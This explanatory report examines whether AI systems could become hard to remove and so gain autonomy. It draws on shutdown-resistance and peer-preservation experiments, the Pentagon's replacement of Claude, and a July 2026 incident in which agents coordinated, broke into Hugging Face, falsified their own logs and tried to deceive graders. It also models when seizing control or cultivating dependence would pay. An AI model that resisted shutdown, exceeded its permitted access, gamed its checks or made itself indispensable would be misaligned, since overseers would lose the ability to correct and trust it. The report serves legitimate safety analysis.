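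Anthropic monitored the use of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, inside the company and reports finding no evasion of oversight and no deliberate underperformance. It found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. Opus 5 also asks more often than earlier models for a say in matters such as the development of its successor. If Anthropic agreed, Opus 5 would advise on its own replacement, much as the models in the benchmark did.

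Other experiments are less encouraging. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes acted to protect itself or another model. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang had four models make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without another model present. Adding a peer raised the self-preservation rate from 1% to 43% in GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% in Gemini 3 Flash. A model that passes a test alone may therefore behave differently in a company that runs several agents side by side.

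### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A system that ignored a shutdown order would not need to warn anyone against removing it. In experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad summarises, 13 models worked through maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they saw a notice that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

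Instructions to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to zero in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. Its rate dropped to 2% when the researchers told it that this instruction took priority over all others.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models' orders had probably confused them. The models had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it, but not clearly told which mattered more. The DeepMind team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted the model as complying only if it ran the command at once. The model complied in 7% of runs with the original instructions and 84% when warned in advance. It complied in all 1,000 runs once the instructions said that shutdown came first and explained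 how to carry it out.

The result held when the researchers told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions also stopped o3 and o4-mini from resisting. With the original wording, all three models complied every time if the shutdown notice arrived after they had finished the maths. This is hard to reconcile with a strong drive to survive, which should not depend on whether any maths problems remain.

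Thorstad adds that the original experiment tested only one task, in which nobody could be seriously harmed, and that most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer came from one model. He accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations but thinks this is little evidence of what they would do if the stakes were catastrophic.

The two research teams disagree less than this suggests. A member of Schlatter's team has since said that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task, and that the team never claimed to have found a will to survive. They and others still dispute how reassuring that should be. One critic of the DeepMind reply argued that a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning in the dangerous way, and that an instruction blocks only the action it names. One of the DeepMind researchers answered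 that a model that gives up the behaviour when told to is much safer than one that pursues the same aim across tasks, because developers can control the first through its instructions.

The critic's point matters more for warnings than for shutdown itself. An order to allow shutdown does not forbid a system to argue against it beforehand, so a system could obey every shutdown order immediately and still have spent a year persuading its overseers not to give one. Thorstad cites an influential 2015 definition that treats these as separate requirements. A well-behaved system must tolerate attempts to switch it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive the people in charge. The maths experiments tested only the first requirement.

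### Warnings repeated over months

In the Two-role Benchmark, each scenario ends once the model answers a direct question. A deployed agent would have to choose when to raise the subject, perhaps in a routine report shortly before a budget review, and keep its claims consistent when an engineer asked for figures. The benchmark also did not measure whether anyone would believe the model's arguments. A manager might have quickly dismissed the "integration costs" after asking where they came from.

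Over months, an agent could also earn the trust that leads managers to believe its warnings. Suppose the managers initially think their agent is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful agent gives false alarms in 10% of harmless cases, and an alarmist one in 80%. The managers ask about three small components, and the agent correctly says that each is safe to remove. A careful agent would give no false alarms in three harmless cases about 73% of the time, and an alarmist one less than 1% of the time, so the managers should now be almost 99% sure that theirs is careful.

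If the agent then warns them that removing it would stop the shop, their estimate of the chance of a stoppage should rise from 30% to 79%. Without its three earlier answers about other components, the estimate would have risen only to just under half. This calculation assumes that the agent is as honest about its own removal as it was about three components it had no reason to defend. A system that wanted to stay could answer honestly about everything else and still exaggerate the effects of removing it.

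An experiment on such warnings would need a model that keeps notes from one session to the next, overseers who make a series of real decisions, and researchers who know in advance what each removal would break. The benchmark and the shutdown tests meet only the last requirement, and only in simplified form.

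## How reluctance to lose a system turns into more autonomy

If the online shop's managers believe the shop would stop running without their agent, they have a reason to keep it, but not yet a reason to let it do more. Some real overseers have faced a similar choice. In 2026 the Pentagon found it depended on one company's AI model and decided to remove it just before a war. Later that year, two AI developers paused work on some of their most capable systems.

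### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

Anthropic said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose kind, on the US government's classified networks. In July 2025, it and three other AI companies signed defence contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on those networks.

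Military staff used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. It also ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Claude had little autonomy in this work. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, compares it to a chatbot on top of existing software, with no connection to weapons.

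On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that used Claude. Anthropic then asked Palantir about the model's role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, worried that the software might refuse a task or stop working in the next such operation. He took this concern to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Michael recalls the leadership realising that they were "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

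The two sides disagree about what Anthropic had asked. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the company called its question routine and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied raising any concerns with Palantir. Press reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court said the company had raised concerns.

Michael also explained how the dependence arose. He said Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department, while other AI companies had not pursued such customers as aggressively or sent engineers to work alongside them. An early security clearance and good salesmanship seem to account for most of the dependence.

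#### The dispute over terms of use

In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to drop both prohibitions.

The Pentagon threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stop using Claude, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to keep supplying a version without the limits. According to Mint's *Pentagon taps Boeing, Lockheed Martin in first step to blacklist Anthropic*, one official admitted that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" but promised that Anthropic would face consequences. Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February.

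News reports give several dates for the designation that followed, because the government made it in steps:

- **27 February.** President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk.
- **3 March.** Hegseth made the formal determination.
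- **4 March.** Anthropic received notice of it by email.
- **5 March.** The Pentagon announced it publicly.
- **6 March.** The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most, which meant by 2 September.

The designation dates from 3 March, according to both Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) and the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so two courts could later reach different results.

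For the next six months, the department barred contractors from using Claude in their military work but required Anthropic to keep supplying it to the department, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces were fighting Iran at the time, and people familiar with the operations said Claude had become central to them, according to Manson and Eastland's *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk*.

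#### Users who did not want to stop

Many people who worked with Claude thought the order was a mistake. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes staff who were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

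Others obeyed because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this". Some of them went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. One contractor complained that Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A senior official agreed that developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

The Pentagon case is the reverse of what Taylor found on company boards, where the directors who made the decision were the reluctant ones. The Pentagon users who lost most by the change had no say in it, and Hegseth, who did, would not have to redo their work in Excel. The users' reluctance could slow the removal but not prevent it.

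#### How long replacement took

Estimates of the time needed varied from minutes to a year and a half, mainly because people were estimating different jobs. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, the chief executive of a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

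Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven, which included prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. Staff had to learn a new model's mistakes, and Kahn worried that for a while they would keep checking for Claude's errors and miss those of its replacement. By contrast, the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

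By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. On 10 September, eight days after the deadline, Michael said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Maven had moved months earlier.

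When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities", and added that the Pentagon was not using it for supply-chain work either. His answers, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), leave open whether some other use continued.

The Pentagon missed its deadline, apparently by only weeks, and took far less time than Saunders had suggested. Nearly all of this comes from Michael, who had pressed for the removal. Nobody outside the department seems to have confirmed that it finished the removal, or measured how well the new models do the old work.

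The legal dispute was still open in November. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, set aside one of the two designations, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Administration officials also disagreed with each other. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" in early September and that Michael reaffirmed the label the next day.

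#### A quarrel with the company, not the model

The Pentagon's dispute was with Anthropic, over the company's terms of use. The appeals court's majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). These accounts don't suggest that Claude did anything to make the department depend on it. No one has reported that it argued against its removal or asked for wider access.

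The model's behaviour also came up in the case, for a different reason. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the model after delivery. The court still held that Anthropic could shape future versions through training. A system trying to become indispensable would have had good reason to avoid such refusals, because they strengthened the case for removing it.

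Anthropic was the party in this dispute that most resembled a client government. It was the only supplier of something its patron, the Pentagon, needed in a war, but it still could not get its terms accepted. As in Saigon in 1963, the client's leverage lasted only until the patron preferred an alternative. Discovering that it depended on Anthropic gave the Pentagon a reason to end that dependence. Michael contacted OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and he said he wanted every developer's models on the same terms "because I need redundancy".

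The Pentagon also wanted to give the model more freedom by removing the limit on autonomous weapons, while Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough for them. Hegseth made this demand of AI suppliers in general, so fear of losing Claude does not explain it.

The court also considered whether Hegseth should have tried a milder measure. The majority accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. Restricting a system in detail can take more effort than removing it. An overseer who lacks the time for detailed restrictions and is unwilling to remove the system may be tempted to leave it in place without them.

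### Developers that paused their own systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both developers then stopped some of their work, including some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

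| What stopped | When it became public | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning | 18 August | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | By 25 September | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
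| OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 28 September | Shelved |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August) describes Anthropic's. Anthropic also halted hacking tests by outside evaluators. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

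Neither company appears to have published how much money the pauses cost. The visible effect was delay, ranging from two weeks of training to the loss of a planned product launch. Such delays matter in a business where rivals release better models every few months.

OpenAI resumed on stricter terms. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would limit the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers. In July it had restored access for its long-horizon model, which is built to work for long stretches, under added monitoring. That model's autonomy was conditional on OpenAI's monitoring tools. If better monitoring works, it can justify returning the same permissions to a model that is no more trustworthy than before.

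Stricter terms did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced the wider pause. (The Associated Press linked the wider pause instead to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.)

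The developers therefore did what the online shop's managers were too reluctant to do. But they mostly stopped training, tests and a product that nobody outside yet relied on, and their customers could keep using earlier models. The September pause is a harder test because it also covered the use of the most capable models with tools, which OpenAI's own staff may have relied on. Even so, a developer that pauses for a few weeks expects to get its system back, while the shop's managers would have to do without theirs.

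### From keeping a system to freeing it

#### Approval becomes a bottleneck

Suppose the managers of the online shop keep their agent after a year but pay an engineer $15,000 a month to read every change before it takes effect. The agent had been adding as much to the shop's output as ten engineers, but it now spends so much time waiting for her that it adds only half as much. The shop loses the work of five engineers, worth $75,000 a month, so the restriction costs $90,000 a month in total. After ten months, it will have cost as much as replacing the agent.

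Now suppose the managers think there is a 2% chance that the agent is harmful, and a harmful agent could cost them $20 million, so the expected harm is $400,000. If careful review would prevent three-quarters of that harm, the review is worth $300,000 to them. The shop spends that much in less than three and a half months. A manager who looked only at these figures would then stop the reviews, even though they work and nobody has learned anything new about the agent.

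These figures are illustrative, and they include the harm only as a single risk. If the same risk recurred every month, the reviews would be worth keeping permanently. A sensible manager would also use the first three months to find out what the strange changes in the payment code were for. Still, the example shows how reluctance to lose a system could lead to more autonomy for it. The more the agent produces, the more the shop loses by removing it or making it wait, whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

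Anthropic and the company that He and colleagues studied both ran into this bottleneck with code review. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had found that people had to intervene in more than half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour research tasks.

#### People approve by habit

An approval step can lose most of its value even if the overseer keeps it. Anthropic's paid testers had a 13.6% chance of stopping a dangerous command. If an agent tried five such commands under reviewers with the same chance of stopping each one, and the chances were independent, all five would get through almost half the time.

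The managers would then have a long log of approved actions with no refusals. These approvals are evidence about the agent only if somebody would have refused a bad request, and the log mostly reflects people's habit of clicking "approve". The managers might still read it as a good record and a reason to extend the agent's permissions.

But people can approve prompts out of habit without being reluctant to lose the system, just as they click through cookie notices on websites they will never visit again. When Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with an automated check, the agent gained autonomy and users lost a safeguard they were hardly using. The change probably also made users somewhat safer, since the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

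#### Rivals move faster

A company that reviews its agent's work carefully may lose customers to one that does not. AI developers face the same pressure when they consider pausing development. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor and Transformer reported that month.

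In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should coordinate its pace, and he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised that OpenAI would host them too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. That summer's pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, at least for weeks at a time.

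Competition also weakened the limits on military use. OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and said it had sought similar protections, but it later had to amend the agreement. Altman conceded he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

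However, the same competition made Claude easier to replace. Hegseth would have had much less leverage if no other developer had been willing to supply the Pentagon. Rivalry between developers makes an overseer less dependent on any one system, but it also gives the overseer less time to check the system it chooses.

#### Each exception becomes the new baseline

The shop's managers approved wider access for an urgent repair without setting a date to withdraw it, and other work soon came to rely on that access. Before the repair, people had to argue that it was safe to widen the agent's permissions, but now anyone who wants to narrow them has to argue that the current access is dangerous and explain why orders will take longer.

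Defaults can have the same effect. Now that Claude Code's automated check is the default, users who want to approve each step themselves have to switch back, and most people leave defaults alone.

In an index published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. To return to February's arrangement, people would have to take back about a quarter of the work.

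The index measures the model's role rather than its permissions, and humans still supervise the work it counts as led by Claude. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The rise may also have little to do with reluctance, because the company released more capable models over the same six months and would have wanted to give them more to do.

An expiry date can stop an exception from becoming permanent if somebody is willing to enforce it. The Pentagon largely kept to its 180-day limit, but the requirement that Reagan certify El Salvador every six months never stopped the aid.

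### Agent-5 in the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a fictional scenario written to forecast how AI might develop. In one of its two endings, a company keeps using a system it has reason to distrust, and that system designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves its predecessor's aims. Agent-5 is so useful to leaders in the company and the government that people who work with it dread losing it, and they hand over more and more decisions. The story illustrates how a system's usefulness could make people reluctant to lose it and lead them to give it more autonomy, but it isn't evidence that this would happen, because Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined each step.

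### Continued use or more autonomy

Reluctance to lose Claude kept it in use at the Pentagon for longer. The department needed it in a war, and staff who liked it delayed replacing it. But none of the accounts describes anyone widening Claude's permissions to avoid losing it, and the department eventually paid to replace it. When OpenAI brought back its own systems, it gave them tighter limits.

Claude Code is the opposite case. Its users gave it more autonomy, but they could take it back with a keystroke, and convenience is enough to explain their behaviour. Settling the matter would require a real case in which an overseer distrusts a system, cannot do without it, and then loosens its restrictions because they have become too expensive. The online shop example meets these conditions but is hypothetical.

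There are still reasons to expect real cases in which reluctance to lose a system leads overseers to give it more autonomy. The Pentagon discovered its dependence suddenly, through a dispute with a company that openly refused its terms. An agent that never refuses anything would give its overseers no such warning. Newspapers also report removals and lawsuits, but probably not a busy team giving an agent more access, so the public cases may make overseers look firmer than they usually are.

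The Pentagon also distrusted only one supplier, so it could move its work to other companies' models and keep most of the benefits of AI. If Hegseth had doubted every available model, the alternative to Claude would have been many people working in Excel. His department might then have found it much harder to give up Claude, or to insist on checking everything the models did.

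## What a system would need to do this on purpose

The Pentagon came to depend on Claude without any reported effort by the model. A system that set out to make its overseers depend on it would need an aim that outlasts any one task and some way to pursue that aim across separate sessions and copies. It would also need to know how its overseers evaluate and replace it, and to avoid detection for months. Making itself indispensable would also have to serve its aim better than behaving well or waiting.

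Much of the evidence on these requirements comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark and meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened instead. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

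Their report has unusual weaknesses. OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they left most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators didn't notice the agents lying, but they aren't confident they would have caught it.

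### Coordination across copies and sessions

Developers usually run many copies of a model at once, and a copy may know nothing about what the others are doing. If one copy of the online shop's agent made the code harder to follow on Monday, a copy that started work on Tuesday could continue the plan only if it knew about it.

The agents in the July incident found a way to coordinate within hours. One of them, stuck on an exercise it judged impossible, discovered it could leave messages where others would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

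The agents also passed work on to each other. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent started the same exercise with a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent then organised hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Agents that were running out of budget volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own results, because the findings would help the rest. The investigators saw no sign of the free-riding that Elias found among Afghan officials.

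A later batch of agents then found the old messages and adopted the first batch's method of signing messages to prove who wrote them. A practice can therefore pass from one group of agents to the next through written records, even if none of the first group is still running.

The coordination was often poor. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated a colleague. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. The agents' readiness to cooperate may also have come from training, since one OpenAI researcher said the company had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases.

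An agent in an ordinary company could coordinate across sessions more easily, because each session can read the notes and code that the last one left, though the managers can read them too.

### Aims that last beyond one task

The agents in July worked together for days, but mostly to pass their exercises. The investigators had an AI classifier examine 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer, the program that would mark their work, or access to it. This was the main motive for about 60 agents, while roughly 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. Staying in use was not among the seven motives the classifier listed. But two-thirds of the agents showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, which is closer to seeking power. The investigators did not have time to check these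 classifications carefully.

One of them called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on a copy of the post suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. The classifier's results fit this explanation, as do the shutdown experiments in which models stopped resisting once they had finished their maths problems.

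That is only partly reassuring, because some tasks have no end. If the managers tell their agent to keep the shop running, removing it would interrupt its task. The agent could then have a reason to make itself hard to remove, even if its only aim is the one the managers gave it.

The incident is also weak evidence about the systems that companies use. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Developers report milder behaviour in the system cards they publish with their models, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5. But they are assessing their own products, and they could miss a long-term aim that surfaced only in particular circumstances.

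### Knowledge of how overseers evaluate and replace it

The July agents worked hard to learn how OpenAI would grade them. From the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI was running no such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents spent days trying to deceive the grader they expected, even though they already had answers that would have earned full marks.

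So they were highly motivated to study the evaluation but drew a false conclusion about it. A system trying to become indispensable could make the same kind of mistake, for example by spending months complicating a program that its overseers already planned to scrap.

A system might find out about its replacement more easily than about its evaluation. A company's contract dates, budget and talks with other suppliers may be in files the agent reads for its work. In the blackmail experiment Thorstad recounts, Claude learned of its planned shutdown from emails. Models also seem to be getting better at recognising tests, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Present systems probably come closer to meeting this requirement than any of the other four.

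### Acting unnoticed for months

At least 20% of the agents in July showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained some falsified activity. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they concede that better ones would have been harder to spot. The agents were nearly always trying to fool the automated scorer. There were only a few weak signs that they were trying to avoid human attention, such as a harmless-sounding description on a malicious file.

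The agents also did little to avoid notice. On 4 July, before the main incident, they generated so much activity that they caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused some tests, erased the messages agents had left for each other and restarted on 7 July. By 8 July, the new agents were communicating again. OpenAI researchers said the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. This pattern lasted two months but spanned many separate runs, so it is not evidence that any agent hid a plan for that long.

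The agents also made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, so the investigators could often read why they had done something. A plan that lasted months would produce a lot of this reasoning, and overseers could find it as long as the system kept writing it down and they checked.

Cultivating dependence would require much less concealment than breaking in. The shop's agent would write complicated code and leave gaps in its notes rather than steal passwords. Hurried programmers do the same, so an engineer who noticed one instance would have little reason to suspect the agent unless she also noticed that the gaps tended to make it harder to replace.

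### A payoff that beats behaving well or waiting

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a self-interested system would gain by openly defying its overseers. In his model, the system receives a reward *r* in every period it runs, and its overseers have a probability *p* of shutting it down in each period. The discount factor *γ* measures its patience, as *δ* does in Powell's model. A system that complies can expect a total of

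*r* / [1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)]

A system that seizes control immediately pays a single cost *C*, misses one period's reward and is then safe for good, so it can expect

*γr* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

If *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, complying is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* minus any reward the system loses by doing so. Seizing control is therefore the better choice if that loss is below about 49*r*. If *γ* is 0.9, complying is worth 9.2*r* and seizing control at most 9*r*, so the system should comply even if it would lose nothing by seizing control.

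Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds and that a misaligned system cares only about its reward. Cultivating dependence is slower, and it only makes removal less likely. A variation on his model can allow for this. Suppose the shop's managers have a 10% chance of replacing their agent in any month, perhaps because a better one has come out. If the agent spent a year quietly making itself harder to replace, that monthly chance would fall to 2%. But it risks being caught and removed in every month that it follows this plan. The table shows how many months of use the agent can expect, with later months discounted.

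| Agent's patience (*γ*) | Monthly risk of being caught | Value of behaving well | Value of cultivating dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 5% | 9.2 | 7.4 |
| 0.90 | 2% | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The plan pays only in the first row, where the agent is patient and its overseers are unlikely to catch it. Even there the gain is small, because an agent with a 10% monthly chance of replacement has only a 28% chance of lasting the year it needs. Behaving well could easily be the better plan. If good work alone cut the chance of replacement from 10% to 8%, it would be worth 11.2 months to the patient agent. (All of these probabilities are invented.)

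Waiting for a better opportunity has the same drawback as a slow plan, since the agent will probably be gone before the opportunity comes. In Saklakov's model, waiting never helps, because each period adds another risk of shutdown. Waiting could make sense for a system that expected later versions to continue its plan.

### How an AI system differs from a client government

Diem governed South Vietnam for about eight years, much longer than AI models have recently stayed in the lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how long each model has held the top score on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that took the lead after it, up to June 2026, held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days.

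Some of these changes at the top were too small to be statistically meaningful. A company may also keep an older model for years after it loses the lead if switching is expensive, and a system that cultivated dependence would be trying to make it so. Still, its overseers are offered something better several times a year, whereas American officials in Saigon believed for most of Diem's rule that they had nobody better.

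A developer also has powers over its model that no patron has over a client. It can retrain the model, go back to an earlier version, or test thousands of copies in invented situations to see what they would do. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The United States had no comparable option with Diem's government, and it had no transcript of his private reasoning. The managers of the online shop have less control than a developer. They can switch their agent off, but they would probably have to ask the company that sells it to retrain it or look inside it.

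In other respects an AI system is better placed than a client government. It works inside its overseer's organisation, where it may write the software, summarise the incident reports and review proposed changes, whereas El Salvador's army had to influence Washington from outside. One model can also work for thousands of companies at once, so a single habit, such as leaving incomplete notes, could make all of them more dependent on it.

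An AI system may help build its successor, as Claude already does at Anthropic, whereas Diem did not help prepare the generals who replaced him.

### Whether a system would work for later versions

If models are usually replaced before people come to depend on them, the strategy makes sense only for a system willing to work for its successors' benefit. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional variation on *AI 2027*, describes such a system. Its misaligned AI, Agent-4, steers the company's research so that later models will share its aims, and makes plans in case its overseers shut it down.

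They do shut it down, and Agent-4 then offers itself to other governments. It reasons that the United States and China could do without it because each had a comparable system, while most other countries have none. This extends the argument about how hard a system is to replace to whole countries, but the story is fiction, including Agent-4's loyalty to its descendants.

The July incident is some evidence of that loyalty. Agents handed over their work and gave up their own chances to help others, and agents running on two different models took part. But these agents were all running in the same few days and looking for a way to pass the exercises. An agent that helps another agent with a shared problem might not help a model that does not exist yet.

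A new model may also have different aims. The developer chooses its training, and a misaligned system that wanted to pass on its own aims would have much the same difficulty as developers do in giving models the aims they intend. Agent-4 succeeds only because, in the story, it is better at AI research than any human. A system's successors also might not benefit from the dependence it created. If the shop's agent filled the program with private formats, its successor might struggle with them as much as a rival would, and a rival that learned to read them would gain the advantage.

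If a system wants to keep running, being replaced by a successor defeats that aim, but if it wants some outcome in the world, a successor that wants the same outcome will do just as well. Migliarini and colleagues found that models resisted replacement less when the new model was a further-trained version of the old one, which hints that models make some such distinction. A system that cares about the outcome would be easier to replace, but it might also have more reason to leave its successor in a strong position.

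### Dependence that training rewards

Dependence could also grow when the system meets none of these requirements, if training rewards the behaviour that produces it. Suppose a developer trains its coding agent by reinforcement learning and scores it partly on whether users come back the next day. Users who get a bug fix with no explanation return 60% of the time, because they can't fix the next bug themselves. Users who also get an explanation return 50% of the time. Over many rounds, training would favour fixes without explanations.

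The resulting agent would have no plan and nothing to hide. It would not need to remember anything between sessions, because every copy would have the same habit. Replacing the model would not help much either, since the developer would probably train the next one with the same score. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting it, though a business that earns more when customers find it hard to leave has little reason to look for the cause.

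This argument is based on how training works, and its percentages are invented. Investigators could try to find out whether training has produced a particular behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs that reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this at OpenAI because their agreed scope excluded the behaviour's origins in training.

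The cause matters because some remedies work for one cause and fail for the other. If the score produced the habit, the developer can change the score, for instance by rewarding repairs that a new engineer can understand. If the system has its own aim, the same retraining might teach it to write clear explanations only when it expects somebody to check them.

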